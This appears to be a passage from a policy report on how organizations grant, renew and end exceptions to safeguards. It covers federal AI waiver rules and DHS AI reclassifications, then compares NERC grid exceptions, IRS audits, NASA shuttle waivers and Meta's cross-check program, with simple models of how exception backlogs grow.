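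The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) filled in the compliance fields for 90 deployed high-impact AI uses, including tools that help doctors read colonoscopies and breast exams. It moved four others back to pre-deployment or retired them, which meant they no longer had to comply. The Labor Department said it had paused or discontinued every use that did not meet the requirements.

Other agencies had neither finished the checks nor reported a waiver. EPA's one deployed high-impact use had not met all the requirements. NASA told FedScoop that its only high-impact use had proper guardrails, but its inventory showed that nobody had completed the independent review. The Departments of Transportation, Commerce, Justice, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services (HHS) had posted no update and did not respond to FedScoop.

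### Homeland Security's update in July

DHS's decisions needed the most explanation because it uses AI in policing and immigration. In January 2026 it listed 51 active uses as high-impact and another 46 as presumed high-impact but determined not to be, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026). The 46 included ELITE, a tool from the software company Palantir that helps immigration officers find leads. DHS reasoned that the tool produced only standardized address data, which was not a principal basis for a decision. But an address can still determine whom officers visit, so whether it is a principal basis depends on what else they check before they go.

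Mobile Fortify, an app that identifies people from their faces or fingerprints, was on the high-impact list. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the DHS agency that arrests and deports people, had been using it since May 2025. By January, ICE had not finished an impact assessment, a monitoring plan, a fail-safe or an appeal process for it.

DHS generally filled in its missing information in July, three months late. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reported that DHS also downgraded a border identity app for travelers without giving a reason and erased the safeguard information it had previously published. ICE moved a license-plate tracking tool back to pilot status, although the tool had been operating since September 2025. Pilots are exempt from the minimum practices, but changing a tool's status does not limit its scale.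 ICE also deleted the tool's safeguard fields, which had all read "in-progress".

Some changes tightened controls on AI. DHS reclassified one airport screening tool as high-impact and described its safeguards, though it marked the appeal process "not applicable". ICE retired its "Hurricane Score", which since 2019 had rated immigrants from one to five on how likely they were to flee. Retirement is one outcome OMB wanted for systems that agencies cannot bring into compliance, but the deadline may not have been the reason. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution guessed that the tool had not helped ICE as intended.

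### Did agencies comply, or avoid needing waivers?

Agencies may have issued few waivers because they met the requirements. The best evidence is VA, which has more high-impact uses than all other agencies combined and reported on every one it had deployed. Agencies had also known about similar requirements since March 2024, so nearly all of them may have been able to comply by 2026 without needing many waivers.

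But compliance would have to be almost perfect to explain so few waivers. VA's 90 deployed uses must each meet seven practices, which makes 630 requirements. If one requirement in 100 were impossible or harmful to meet on time, VA alone would need about six waivers. The flexible wording probably explains some of the gap, because it lets an agency decide that an appeal or a fail-safe is unnecessary and still count as compliant. A completed field in an inventory also doesn't prove that the entry is accurate.

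The other explanation is that agencies relabeled uses or kept quiet. Agencies reported about 3,600 uses for 2025, 12% of them high-impact, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. They presumed another 110 uses to be high-impact but determined that those uses were not. For many of these, they said the AI was not the "principal basis" for a decision. Wirtschafter called that definition extremely narrow. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, said it would be much easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process.

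That narrow reading predates the 2026 deadline. Just Security, a law and policy journal, criticized DHS for interpreting the 2024 categories the same way. So the 110 findings do not prove that agencies relabeled uses to meet the deadline, but they do show that most of the discretion lies in deciding which uses the categories cover. Waivers could be almost unused because officials rarely decide that a use falls under the safeguards in the first place.

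HHS listed only two of its nearly 450 AI uses as high-impact, although OMB's definition specifically covers health and safety. FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact.’ It stands out* reported that HHS had put four uses in the stricter categories in 2024, and that none of them was high-impact in the next inventory. One of the four was a tool that was supposed to recommend which reports about the safety of children released from government care staff should read first. A similar entry a year later mentioned only extracting facts and checking that forms were complete. The lower label may be correct if HHS removed the ranking function, but children face the same risk with fewer safeguards if it only rewrote the description.

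The Small Business Administration had identified no high-impact AI uses, but its inspector general found a pilot missing from the agency's AI inventory that flagged possible fraud in pandemic loans. According to *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (Bracken, 2026), the inspector general believed the pilot was high-impact, but managers said it was not. OMB's list of uses presumed to be high-impact includes detecting fraud in government services, so the managers at least had to document their reasons. The agency had no process for identifying high-impact uses and has since agreed to develop one.

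The evidence suggests that agencies' waiver counts partly reflect compliance, and that relabeling, flexible wording and missing reports explain much of the rest. The counts are therefore a poor measure of how many safeguards agencies have relaxed. An agency that grants ten waivers and publishes its reasons may run its AI more carefully than one that reports none.

### Data that would settle it

Agencies could start by publishing a dated history of each use's label and of changes to the software. Suppose an agency downgrades a tool on March 30. If engineers removed its scoring function on March 20, the new label probably reflects a real change. If nothing about the tool changed that spring, the agency either corrected an old mistake or avoided the checks, and its written finding should show which. Tracking these changes requires permanent identification numbers, which not every agency maintains,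 so a renamed tool can look like a new one.

Usage logs would show whether agencies stopped using noncompliant systems. If an agency's inventory lists a tool as retired on April 3 but staff ran 2,000 searches with it the following week, the inventory is wrong. Signed and dated impact assessments would show whether agencies did the checks before the deadline or months later. Agencies could also publish the number of waiver requests they refused. Without that number, nobody can distinguish an agency that received no requests from one whose chief AI officer refused them all.

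Agencies can partly test whether AI is a principal basis for their decisions. An agency could give trained officials 100 closed cases in which testers had replaced the AI's recommendation with a wrong one. If the officials followed the wrong recommendation in 80 cases, their decisions were based mainly on the AI's output, even though a person signed each one. If they rejected it in 95, the claim that they judge independently would be much stronger. Counting how often officials agree with the AI in real cases would not be enough, because officials who judge independently may also agree with it when it is right.

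In August 2026, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) told agencies that AI used to evaluate job applicants is generally not high-impact (Alder, 2026, *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring*). It reasoned that when an official independently reviews the supporting data and the AI's logic, the official supplies the justification for the decision. That is sensible if the official does this for every applicant. But if the AI ranks 400 applicants and the official reads only the top 20, the ranking is the main reason the other 380 lost their chance at the job.

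Even a complete inventory would not list every use of AI. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lets agencies report ordinary commercial AI products in bulk, on the grounds that listing every use would be impracticable. If an official used a general chatbot to assess asylum claims, the inventory might therefore show only an entry for office software. An inspector general who interviews staff is more likely to discover such a use.

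### A waiver that reaches prohibited uses

DHS gave its chief AI officer a broader waiver power in a directive that took effect in September 2026. The officer can waive any of the directive's requirements, including its bans on certain uses of AI, according to *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026). One of those bans covers improper large-scale monitoring or tracking of people.

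Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, argued that the ban is not a real rule because the officer can lift it without an expiration date, notice to Congress or the public, or independent review by the privacy and civil rights offices. The directive does require waivers to be consistent with law, regulation and government-wide policy, which should keep OMB's conditions in force for the seven minimum practices. This requirement gives less protection to DHS's own bans, because M-25-21 has no list of prohibited uses that a waiver could contradict.

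The official responsible for promoting AI at DHS can also permit uses that the department considered bad enough to prohibit. Some flexibility may be justified, since a badly worded ban could block a harmless project. But DHS could fix the wording, or let the official waive procedures while only the department's head could waive the bans.

### Autonomous weapons

M-25-21 does not cover AI that is part of a national security system, and intelligence agencies are exempt from its minimum practices. The Defense Department does not have to list its AI uses in the public inventory. Its own Directive 3000.09, last revised in January 2023, covers weapons that can select and attack targets without further human action.

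Under that version, senior officials must review most such weapons before formal development begins and again before the military fields them. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, but not the legal review. The department set this rule for itself, unlike the contract limits it disputed with Anthropic.

The directive gives the power to waive to the department's second-highest official and keeps one check in place even in an emergency. DHS could have protected its bans from waivers in a similar way. But the directive's "urgent military need" is as open to interpretation as OMB's "unacceptable impediment", and skipping a review could do far more harm. Testing may be the only chance to learn that a weapon mistakes an ambulance for a military truck before it fires on one. OMB's publication rule also doesn't cover these weapons, so the public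 cannot use it to find out how often the Pentagon grants a waiver.

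## Setting an end date and making it take effect

Federal AI waivers have no fixed end date, and most exceptions that AI companies grant to customers have no published end date. Restoring a safeguard on the end date is harder than setting the date, because by then people have arranged their work around the safeguard's absence, and the person who asked for the exception has no reason to mention that it is ending.

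### Four ways an exception can end

An organization can schedule a reminder to review the exception, set a date when the permission expires, program the system to restore the safeguard, or name an event that voids the permission. The choice matters most if everyone forgets about the exception.

| Way of ending | Main cost | What happens if nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| Review reminder | Almost nothing | The safeguard stays off, with permission |
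| End date on paper | Staff time to track dates and decide on renewals | The safeguard stays off, without permission |
| Automatic restoration | Engineering, testing and possible outages | The safeguard comes back on |
| Voiding event | Defining the event and watching for it | The safeguard stays off, unless software detects the event and restores it |

The hypothetical insurer that switched off the violence filter on its claims assistant until June 30 could send its head of product a reminder in early June. But that person may be busy or may have left the company, and even a conscientious one will be tempted to wait, because turning the filter back on would mostly bring complaints. Copying the safety officer helps a little. Still, a reminder is enough only for an exception so small that it would hardly matter if it became permanent.

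A written end date makes someone accountable if an exception runs over. If permission to turn off a filter ends on June 30 and the filter is still off on July 1, the team is operating without permission, and an auditor can report a clear breach. The US tax agency's one-year limit worked this way. But the date alone doesn't turn the filter back on, so just as many harmful requests get through as before. The company's records may even become less accurate, because a register that drops expired entries will show less risk although the risk remains and is now unauthorized. An entry should stay open until someone has checked that the safeguard is working again.

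Automatic restoration reduces the risk without needing anyone's attention, but it can fail. If a scheduled task is meant to turn the filter on at midnight and the task crashes, the filter stays off and nobody is notified. It is safer for the assistant to check for a valid permission each time it handles a request and skip the filter only if it finds one, so that the filter applies whenever the permission is lost or expired. Staff could still enter an end date decades away, so the software should reject any date beyond the maximum term.

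When an exception ends, software can restore a safeguard only if it already exists. If a bank has permission to use a loan model before validating it, the software can't validate the model when that permission ends. It can only stop the model, which is a much bigger step than turning a filter back on.

Ending an exception at an event can fit the reason for it better than ending it on a date. When the insurer switches to a new model version, its old test results no longer apply, whether that happens after two weeks or two years. But an exception that lasts "until engineers retrain the filter" is permanent if nobody starts the retraining. Events can also happen too often. If a new version voids the approval every two months, the team files six requests a year, and the approver may soon stop reading them. The insurer should set both a date and an event, and end the exception at whichever comes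 first.

### Restoring a safeguard without an outage

After six months, other software may depend on the filter being off. Suppose the insurer's engineers have written a program that files a summary of every conversation. The filter turns back on at midnight, blocks an injury description and sends an error message that the program cannot read. The program crashes, and no claims move forward until morning. After such an outage, executives will probably want to stop restoring filters automatically.

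A notice period gives the team time to finish the repair or apply for a renewal. It has to be longer than the approver takes to decide. In the earlier example of an overloaded safety officer, a new request waited about six weeks. With 30 days' notice, even if the team applied on the first day, the filter would return before they had an answer. The company could give 60 days' notice or let the officer handle expiring exceptions first.

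The team can also use the notice period to test the filter on a small share of requests. Suppose restoring the filter has a one-in-five chance of breaking something, and a full outage costs $50,000 a day. The expected loss from a day's outage is then $10,000. If engineers first turn the filter on for 2% of requests for a day, a fault costs about $1,000, the expected loss is $200, and they have the rest of the notice period to fix what they found. A small test can miss faults that appear only under full load, so engineers should restore the filter in stages, on a weekday morning when the people who can repair it are at work.

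Sometimes restoring the safeguard would be more dangerous than leaving it off. If emergency doctors had come to rely on the assistant, a filter that suddenly blocked questions about overdoses could endanger patients. A senior person on call should be able to grant one short extension, perhaps of 72 hours, and record it in the register. If the company allows unlimited emergency extensions, they will become the usual way to renew exceptions.

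### How short terms produce a large backlog

The number of open exceptions equals the number granted per month multiplied by their average duration in months. If an organization grants 10 a month and each lasts six months, the 60 it granted in the past six months are open. The total is also 60 if durations vary but average six months.

Renewals lengthen the average life. Every exception lasts for a first term of L months. If the organization renews each one with probability r, a share r of them get a second term, r² get a third, and so on:

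average life = L × (1 + r + r² + …) = L / (1 − r)

An organization that grants 10 new exceptions a month, each for six months, will eventually have 60 open if it renews none, 120 if it renews half of those that expire, and 600 if it renews 90%. At the 90% rate, an exception approved for six months lasts five years on average.

The formula assumes a steady state, in which the number of new exceptions, the term and the renewal rate have stayed the same long enough that as many exceptions end each month as begin. A new program takes years to reach that state. If it renews 90% of its exceptions, it will have 114 open after one year, about 390 after five and about 530 after ten, so a low count in its second year is weak evidence that the count will stay low.

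If some exceptions never close, the number of open exceptions never levels off. Suppose 5% of new exceptions stay open forever because nobody is responsible for them, while the rest end after one term. The ordinary ones level off at 57, but the permanent ones increase by six a year and reach 60 after ten years. With any permanent share above zero, the permanent exceptions eventually outnumber the ordinary ones.

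Real exceptions also differ in how likely they are to be renewed. Suppose nine in ten end after one term, while the other one has a 98% chance of renewal every time. Managers who look only at first renewals will see a rate of about 10% and expect 67 open exceptions. The actual number is 354, because the few exceptions that keep getting renewed accumulate. Organizations should instead track the share renewed among all the end dates that come up, which here is 83%. The formula still works if r is that share.

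A short term therefore does little if renewal is routine. Suppose the organization with 600 open exceptions cuts its term from six months to three, but repairs take as long as before. Exceptions still last five years on average, so the renewal rate rises to 95% and 600 remain open. Renewal decisions double from 100 a month to 200, which take 600 hours a month at three hours each, and reviewers under that pressure will probably approve even more. If the organization instead kept its six-month term and refused 20% of renewals rather than 10%, the number of open exceptions would fall by half, to 300.

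Shorter terms help when people have forgotten to close exceptions they no longer need. Indiana combines its six-month limit with a ban on automatic renewal, so someone must request each extension. The effect on the backlog depends on how often these requests are refused.

### Exceptions on the North American power grid

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the power grid's security rules, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them for the United States. In 2008 FERC told NERC to set up "technical feasibility exceptions" for equipment that cannot meet a computer security rule, so that utilities would not have to scrap working machines early. According to NERC's *2024 Annual Report on Wide-Area Analysis of Technical Feasibility Exceptions* (2024), FERC wanted the process to include substitute measures, a repair plan, regular reviews and a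 timeline for ending each exception, unless the utility could justify not having a timeline. Counts of these exceptions have been published for years.

NERC's *2020 Annual Report* explains that many of the exceptions are for devices that cannot block repeated password guesses or raise an alarm about them. Other devices cannot make users change their passwords. Utilities compensate by isolating the devices from other networks, tightening firewalls and restricting physical access.

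| Year ending June 30 | Active exceptions | New | Ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Over 4,300 (in September) | 342 | No total given |
| 2019 | 426 | No total given | No total given |
| 2020 | About 350 | No total given | 7 or 51 |
| 2022 | 335 | No total given | 30 |
| 2023 | 329 | No total given | 28 |
| 2024 | 329 | 31 | 44 |

Most of the decline came from a change in the rules, so it is weak evidence that utilities had replaced their old equipment. Troutman Energy Report's *NERC Submits Wide-Area Analysis on Use of Technical Feasibility Exceptions* (2015), a law firm's summary, reported that more than 82% of the active exceptions would end on April 1, 2016, leaving fewer than 800. A new version of the security rules would take effect that day, and it had no comparable requirements that allowed such exceptions.

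The counts after 2016 are more useful for estimating how long exceptions last. NERC's *2022 Annual Report* and *2023 Annual Report* show a nearly constant total, so the steady-state formula roughly applies. Dividing the number of active exceptions by the number that ended that year gives an average life of about 11 years in 2022, 12 in 2023 and 7 in 2024. Exceptions with six-month terms would last ten years on average if an organization renewed 95% of them each time.

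In 2022, only four of the grid's 335 exceptions had an end date, despite FERC's 2008 instruction about timelines. Exceptions usually end when a utility replaces old equipment with devices that can meet the rule. End dates might have made utilities replace the equipment sooner, or they might only have produced more paperwork. The counts don't show which, because there is no comparison group of similar utilities with firm dates.

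Refusals are rare too. In the year to June 2015, the regional bodies that decide on requests approved 342 new exceptions and refused two. In the year to June 2024, they refused two new requests and five amendments. The reasons for these seven refusals were wrong equipment counts, equipment that needed no exception, a request sent to the wrong region and, in one case, an accident, but never that the risk was too high.

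NERC argues that the exceptions are safe. Its task force found no harm to grid reliability and judged the substitute measures about as secure as full compliance. Auditors check those measures by interviewing staff and sampling evidence. But the task force consists of experts from NERC and the same regional bodies that approve the exceptions. NERC also reports that most substitute measures consist of complying with related security rules, which might not count as substitutes under the payment card standard.

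Even these mandatory, nationally compiled figures have errors. The 2020 report gives seven endings in its text but 51 in a chart, and its total of 400 exceptions seems to include those 51. For 2024, NERC reported a total of 329, but a starting total of 329 plus 31 new exceptions minus 44 endings is 316. An AI company that keeps its register in a spreadsheet should reconcile openings, endings and the total every month, while people still remember what happened.

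The number of exceptions also may not show how much equipment they cover. NERC's *2019 Annual Report* describes two exceptions at one large utility that together covered 7,608 devices. Between 2019 and 2024, the number of exceptions fell by 23%, while the devices they covered fell by 44%, from 19,801 to 11,051. The equivalent for an AI company would be the number of users or requests each exception affects.

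The grid's formal exceptions are now due to end, although the old devices are not due for removal. In 2019 NERC wrote that the record-keeping might be more work than it was worth, and suggested letting utilities make exceptions without prior approval and justify them at audits. It later proposed rules that would let a utility choose an equally effective substitute itself if it can show that its equipment cannot perform a required action. The proposal would also extend this option to six requirements that had no such exception before.

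In *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026), FERC objected that this would create a "self-implementing exceptions process with no reporting obligations". It still approved the new rules in March 2026, but ordered NERC to write clear criteria, make utilities report each use and send FERC anonymized totals every year. It did not require anyone to approve the exceptions. The order took effect on May 26, according to the Federal Register (2026). The new rules replace the old ones about two years later, though utilities can switch earlier.

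The change is reasonable for a device that cannot lock out intruders and never will before the utility scraps it, since asking permission again would not change that. Most AI exceptions are different because software can turn a filter back on within seconds. Exceptions that last ten years on average would be much harder to defend for AI filters than for substation devices.

### Making renewal less routine

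An organization can reduce its backlog of open exceptions by making renewals harder to get or keep. The figures below are invented and build on the earlier case, in which 10 new exceptions a month, six-month terms and a 90% renewal rate leave 600 open.

| Remedy | Example | Open exceptions | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher signature each time | A manager renews 90%, then a director 60%, then an executive 30% | About 160 | The executive signs a stack of forms unread |
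| Cap on renewals | At most two, each with a 90% chance | About 163 | The team files the same exception as a new request |
| Budget of open exceptions | 100 places for the whole organization | 100 | Teams keep unused exceptions to hold their places |
| Charge to the requester | A monthly fee that cuts renewals to 70% | 200 | A rich team treats the fee as the price of permission |

Requiring a more senior person to approve a renewal helps most when that person can assign engineers to the repair, as a director in charge of them can. The renewal form should list what the team has done since the last approval, so that the director can see whether the plan is progressing.

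A cap is simpler and harder to dispute, but it needs a register that tracks the system and the missing safeguard, not just the request number. Otherwise a team can start again by changing the request's title. A cap also works badly when no repair exists. A utility with a device that cannot lock out intruders would have to scrap it, break the rule or pretend that the exception was new. The organization should then openly decide on a permanent arrangement and keep testing the substitute safeguard.

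A budget limits the total number of exceptions, whatever the renewal rate. With a limit of 100 exceptions and 10 new ones a month, the average exception can last only ten months, so the organization has to refuse about 60% of renewals. Managers then have to compare exceptions, which they rarely do when each request arrives alone. But a budget based on a count treats a relaxed profanity filter the same as a relaxed weapons filter, and it encourages teams to combine five small exceptions into one broad one. The budget should instead limit total risk, or at least the number of people and requests affected.

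Charging the requester for each month an exception stays open weakens the incentive to keep it open. The insurer's product team gained $30,000 a month from switching off its filter, while its budget bore only $5,000 of the $50,000 in expected monthly harm. A monthly charge of $45,000 would make the team bear the full amount, and the team would turn the filter back on. Even a monthly charge of $10,000 would add up to $40,000 in four months, which is the cost of the labeled examples for retraining the filter, so the team would have a reason to retrain it quickly.

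But charging teams for exceptions does not help the people who are harmed, and nobody can sensibly price a small chance of a catastrophe. A charge is therefore best for ordinary exceptions with a known fix. For exceptions that could seriously injure people outside the organization, a cap and automatic restoration are safer, because a team cannot pay to keep the safeguard off.

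## What audits and investigations show about exceptions that never end

Investigators have found old, unexamined permissions in the US tax agency's computers, on the Space Shuttle and in Facebook's content moderation. They mostly counted signs of neglect, such as waivers that nobody had reviewed for ten years and accepted risks that nobody could explain. Few counted how many exceptions had remained in force past an end date, although that would be the most useful number.

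### The tax agency's register

IRS policy limited exceptions to one year and required them all to be kept in a central library. TIGTA compared this policy with practice between December 2013 and July 2014. Its auditors interviewed the staff who ran the process and asked for the evidence behind recent exceptions that carried moderate or high risk.

The library was a spreadsheet with about ten columns. It showed which control was missing and when somebody had accepted the risk, but it contained no detailed technical analysis or cost estimates. Some staff had filled in a better form, with space for alternatives considered and each reviewer's comments, but the spreadsheet did not link to those forms. It also left out systems still in development and all of the agency's smaller systems. Staff also listed some exceptions in a single table in each system's security plan, but the table was hard to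 find because a plan could run to several hundred pages.

The executives responsible for computer security said they received briefings on every exception, but they did not know why officials had made the decisions, whether there were alternatives, or what a repair would cost. The auditors then asked the authorizing officials, and only one offered cost estimates or technical reasons. An official had accepted 27 missing or weak controls on one platform, including the lack of a way to tell individual users apart.

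TIGTA did not count how many exceptions had passed the one-year limit, so its audit is not evidence that the limit failed. The audit does suggest that renewals could not have been very useful, because an official reconsidering one of these exceptions would usually have found no earlier analysis to update. TIGTA recommended reviewing the records every quarter, and the IRS agreed to review them every six months.

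In 2023 TIGTA examined the IRS's plans for repairing security weaknesses. A repair that never happens has the same effect as an exception, though the plans themselves are not exceptions. According to Nextgov's *IRS must speed up efforts to resolve IT security weaknesses*, the IRS had created 12,089 plans between January 2005 and August 2022, and 2,555 of them were still open. Recently created plans should still be open, but more than 500 plans were late, including 23 for weaknesses rated critical or high. In a sample of 401 plans, staff had not reviewed 291 (73%) on time.

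A rule that requires regular review does little if the organization has too few people to follow it. The team that managed the plans shrank from 16 people in 2016 to eight in 2022, when it was responsible for 1,800 active plans, or 225 per person. If each plan needed a two-hour review every quarter, reviews alone would fill more than 11 of each person's 13 working weeks in the quarter.

The most informative IRS audit, TIGTA's *Some Corrective Actions to Address Reported Information Technology Weaknesses* (2024), compared the agency's records with its live network. Auditors checked 20 of the 270 repairs that the technology department had marked as complete in fiscal years 2019 to 2022. One was a new process for recording the risk of running outdated software. The IRS had closed that item in September 2021 by producing policies and an internal website.

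In March 2024, an IRS report listed 939 pieces of software on the agency's network that were near or past their retirement date or no longer authorized. The IRS could produce a recorded decision to formally accept the risk for only three of them. It also produced 28 such decisions for software that was no longer running.

The 939 included software with up to two years left before retirement, so some of it was less urgent. But the IRS had agreed in 2014 to improve its central records, and ten years later it still had no central database linking outdated software to risk decisions. It promised to add a field for this.

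### Thousands of waivers on the Space Shuttle

NASA kept far more detailed records than the IRS, but they had become too large to use. Its Critical Items List contained 5,396 shuttle hazards. In 4,222 cases, a failure would destroy the shuttle and kill the crew, and 3,233 of those had waivers. NASA granted a waiver whenever it could not redesign or replace a component on the list. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that more than 36% of the waivers, or over 1,160, had gone ten years without review.

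Many of these waivers may have been justified, because some parts of a spacecraft cannot have a backup and the only way to avoid the risk is not to fly. But over ten years, parts can wear out and engineers can learn things that the original approver did not know. Managers also struggled to find out what their predecessors had accepted, because only the most expert users could use the waiver section of the main problem database.

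After the accident, NASA spent two years reviewing every waiver. It cut the total from nearly 6,000 to about 500, according to Kelly (2005) in *NASA Cuts Down on Space Shuttle Safety Waivers*. Thousands of the waivers covered parts that no longer flew, systems that engineers had since redesigned, or procedures that no longer applied. Others were duplicates, because a single type of problem could produce hundreds of waivers.

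Deleting a waiver for a part that no longer flies does not make any flight safer, although Kelly described the result as 90% fewer known problems. It helped the managers instead, because they could now read the list. Wayne Hale, the program's deputy manager, said the remaining waivers would keep attention on the real problems. When Kelly wrote the article, NASA could not yet say how many of the 500 involved the most critical systems.

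The published counts also measure different things. The investigators' 3,233 covers only the most dangerous components, while the figure of nearly 6,000 covers every known departure from a shuttle requirement. The newspaper Florida Today had found 1,672 waivers in critical systems, about twice as many as when Challenger exploded in 1986. Kelly does not explain why its count is about half the investigators'. Anyone comparing two organizations' exception counts should check whether they use the same definition.

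NASA had cleaned up its waivers once before, after the Challenger accident, and most of those in force in 2003 had been in place since then. A cleanup gives an organization a readable list, but the list will fill up again if people keep granting waivers the same way and nobody has to review the old ones.

### When a lack of accidents counts as proof

The investigators blamed the loss of Columbia on a foam strike and on NASA's habit of accepting such strikes, not on any particular unreviewed waiver. Two flights earlier, foam from the fuel tank had hit a booster rocket. At the review before the next launch, managers repeated their earlier assessments of foam loss and decided to fly. That flight succeeded, and nobody discussed the strike at the review before Columbia's launch. After foam hit Columbia, the head of the mission management team looked up the reasoning behind the earlier decision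 and called it "lousy".

Some of NASA's hazard reports described a hazard as an accepted risk "based on experience from previous flights". A review team had warned NASA in 1999 that the shuttle program was wrongly using its previous success to justify greater risk.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied the Challenger disaster, called this pattern the normalization of deviance. People depart from a standard and nothing bad happens, so they do it again, and eventually the departure becomes the standard. This can happen without anyone being reckless, because each decision differs little from the one before.

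If a hazard destroys one flight in 100, the chance of 50 safe flights in a row is 0.99^50, or about 61%. After 50 flights, managers would probably have a perfect record to point to, even though the hazard was far too dangerous to accept.

The same is true when someone renews an AI exception. Suppose an approver thinks a relaxed filter is equally likely to carry a 1% or a 10% yearly chance of a serious incident. After three years without one, the probability that the exception is the dangerous kind has fallen from 50% to only 43%:

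0.90³ / (0.90³ + 0.99³) ≈ 0.43

That assumes the company would notice every incident. If it would notice only half of them, the probability is 47%. Three years without a known incident are therefore not enough reason to renew an exception. A new test of the compensating control would give the approver much better evidence.

NASA also wrongly put the burden of proof on engineers. They wanted photographs of Columbia's wing while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers refused, so the engineers had to prove there was a danger without the pictures that might have shown it. The investigators argued that people who run dangerous operations must prove that those operations are safe. A team that wants to renew an exception should likewise have to show that the risk is still acceptable, instead of leaving the reviewer to show that it isn't.

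### Meta's list of protected accounts

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has run a program called cross-check that is closer to an AI exception, because it holds back automated content moderation for selected users. According to Meta's *Requesting Oversight Board Guidance on Our Cross-Check System* (2021), the company built it to avoid mistakenly removing posts that break no rules. Meta said it made about 100 million attempts a day to enforce its rules, so even 99% accuracy would mean a million mistakes a day.

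For most users, Meta removes a post as soon as its systems flag it. A post by a user on a cross-check list stays up until people have reviewed it again. The Oversight Board, an independent body that Meta funds, reported in December 2022 that a decision on these users' posts could take more than five days on average. Posts often get most of their views in the first few days, so a late removal may prevent little harm.

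R Street Institute's *Cross-Checking Cross Check* notes that Meta's cross-check list grew to include millions of people. Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board finds cross-check puts 'business concerns' ahead of human rights* reports that leaked documents showed the program had allowed billions of views of posts that Meta would otherwise have removed. Neither source gives yearly figures, so it is unclear how fast the list grew. A list that long is hard to review. If checking whether an account still belonged on it took ten minutes a year, every million accounts would require about 93 full-time employees.

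Even a frank internal review is of limited use if the people who receive it can leave the exception in place. Platformer's *The real scandal inside Facebook's cross-check program* quotes a confidential 2019 review by Meta's own staff, which the Wall Street Journal had obtained. The reviewers called the favoritism "not publicly defensible" and wrote, "We are not actually doing what we say we do publicly." Meta did not ask the Oversight Board for advice until September 2021, shortly after the newspaper published those findings.

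The Oversight Board concluded that Meta's cross-check program served business interests more directly than human rights. Meta could not show that it tracked whether cross-check decisions were more accurate than its ordinary ones, so it lacked good evidence that the program achieved its main purpose. The Board also could not tell whether users who repeatedly broke the rules stayed on the list. It made 32 recommendations.

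Meta accepted many of them at least in part. It said it reviewed most of the lists every year and removed accounts that no longer qualified. It reviewed a small group, mainly former officials and other civic figures, only every three years. Meta also agreed to end some protection sooner when the reason for it disappeared. It gave the example of an athlete who was added to the list for the Tokyo Olympics and removed shortly after the Games.

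These reviews are an improvement, but they mostly check whether an account still fits its category. A senior politician will pass every year while in office, no matter how many rules their posts break. Meta said it would use violations to decide which accounts to review sooner, but that many violations were not enough reason to remove an account from the list. It argued that a mistake could still do damage even if the account had past violations. That is true, but the same argument would justify protecting almost any well-known account permanently.

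Meta also declined to require a second employee to approve each addition, because this would take staff away from urgent cases. It refused to mark protected accounts publicly, saying this could make them targets and encourage people to exploit the system. The security concern is reasonable for a human rights activist but seems weaker for a government ministry or a large advertiser. Secrecy also prevents the public from pointing out entries that look wrong.

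Meta has a better rule for posts that its algorithms select for extra review regardless of who wrote them. If reviewers do not reach a post within a certain time, the previous decision takes effect. Meta said it would explore the same rule for listed users when the number of posts surges. A delay would then no longer automatically favor the person with the exception.

Since early 2022, Meta has also had "technical corrections", which stop enforcement altogether in narrow situations. For example, a reputable publisher may post so often that the spam filter keeps flagging it by mistake. Meta promised to publish each year the number of accounts with these corrections and to add checks when it renews them. It also agreed to search regularly for unintended barriers to enforcement, which is the most unusual of these commitments because most organizations review only the exceptions they know about.

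### When the owner leaves

Exceptions can lose their owners quickly. At the start of 2025, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator, had about 65 people working on information security, about two-thirds of them contractors. By the end of February, the contracts for continuous monitoring and security testing had ended. The chief risk officer and others in the risk office left in March, and the bureau did not replace them, according to American Banker's *CFPB's cybersecurity program 'no longer effective:' OIG says*.

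The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau kept many systems running without a current authorization. It often relied on risk acceptance memorandums, in which an official agrees to run a system despite its risks, but these did not properly document the risks. Federal Reserve OIG's *2025 Audit of the CFPB’s Information Security Program* (2025) attributed this partly to the loss of staff and partly to a "historical reliance" on such memos.

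Briefly's *US CFPB's infosec posture crumbles amid staff exodus* reported that auditors found 35 systems running with expired authorizations or none at all. This is one of the few counts that includes expired authorizations, but it also includes systems that were never authorized, so it gives only an upper limit on how many kept running after their authorizations expired.

The inspector general recommended that the bureau review the memos it had already granted and add analysis or compensating controls where necessary. In June 2026, the Federal Reserve OIG's *Terminations of the 2025 Security Control Reviews for Three CFPB Systems* (2026) announced the end of separate tests on three systems, one of which was among those running without authorization.

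The US Labor Department also lost many staff in 2025. Department of Labor OIG's *FY 2025 FISMA DOL Information Security Report* (2026), a security audit by the accounting firm KPMG, found that the listed owners of two of 15 systems had left. Nobody had reviewed one agreement on sharing data between two systems since it was signed in 2009, although the rules required a review every five years. One of those systems belonged to the inspector general's own office, which told KPMG that it had never had a process for such reviews. The office also had no formal process for tracking whether departures from its standard security settings were corrected. A tool scanned for them, but nobody routinely looked at the results.

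When the owner of an exception leaves, the reason for it is often lost. Suppose a new manager finds a chatbot's filter turned off with no explanation. Turning it back on might break something important that afternoon, and the manager would be blamed. Leaving it off will probably cause no trouble this week, so most people would leave it off. After a few managers have made the same choice, the filter appears to be off by design.

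People also keep exceptions because they don't have to do anything to keep them. The Oversight Board found that Meta did not tell users they were on its lists, so even someone who objected to special treatment could not give it up. At the IRS, officials could accept a risk without showing what the repair would cost, so nobody could judge whether the savings justified the risk. Recording the repair cost would at least let the next official compare it with the risk.

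### What many small risks add up to

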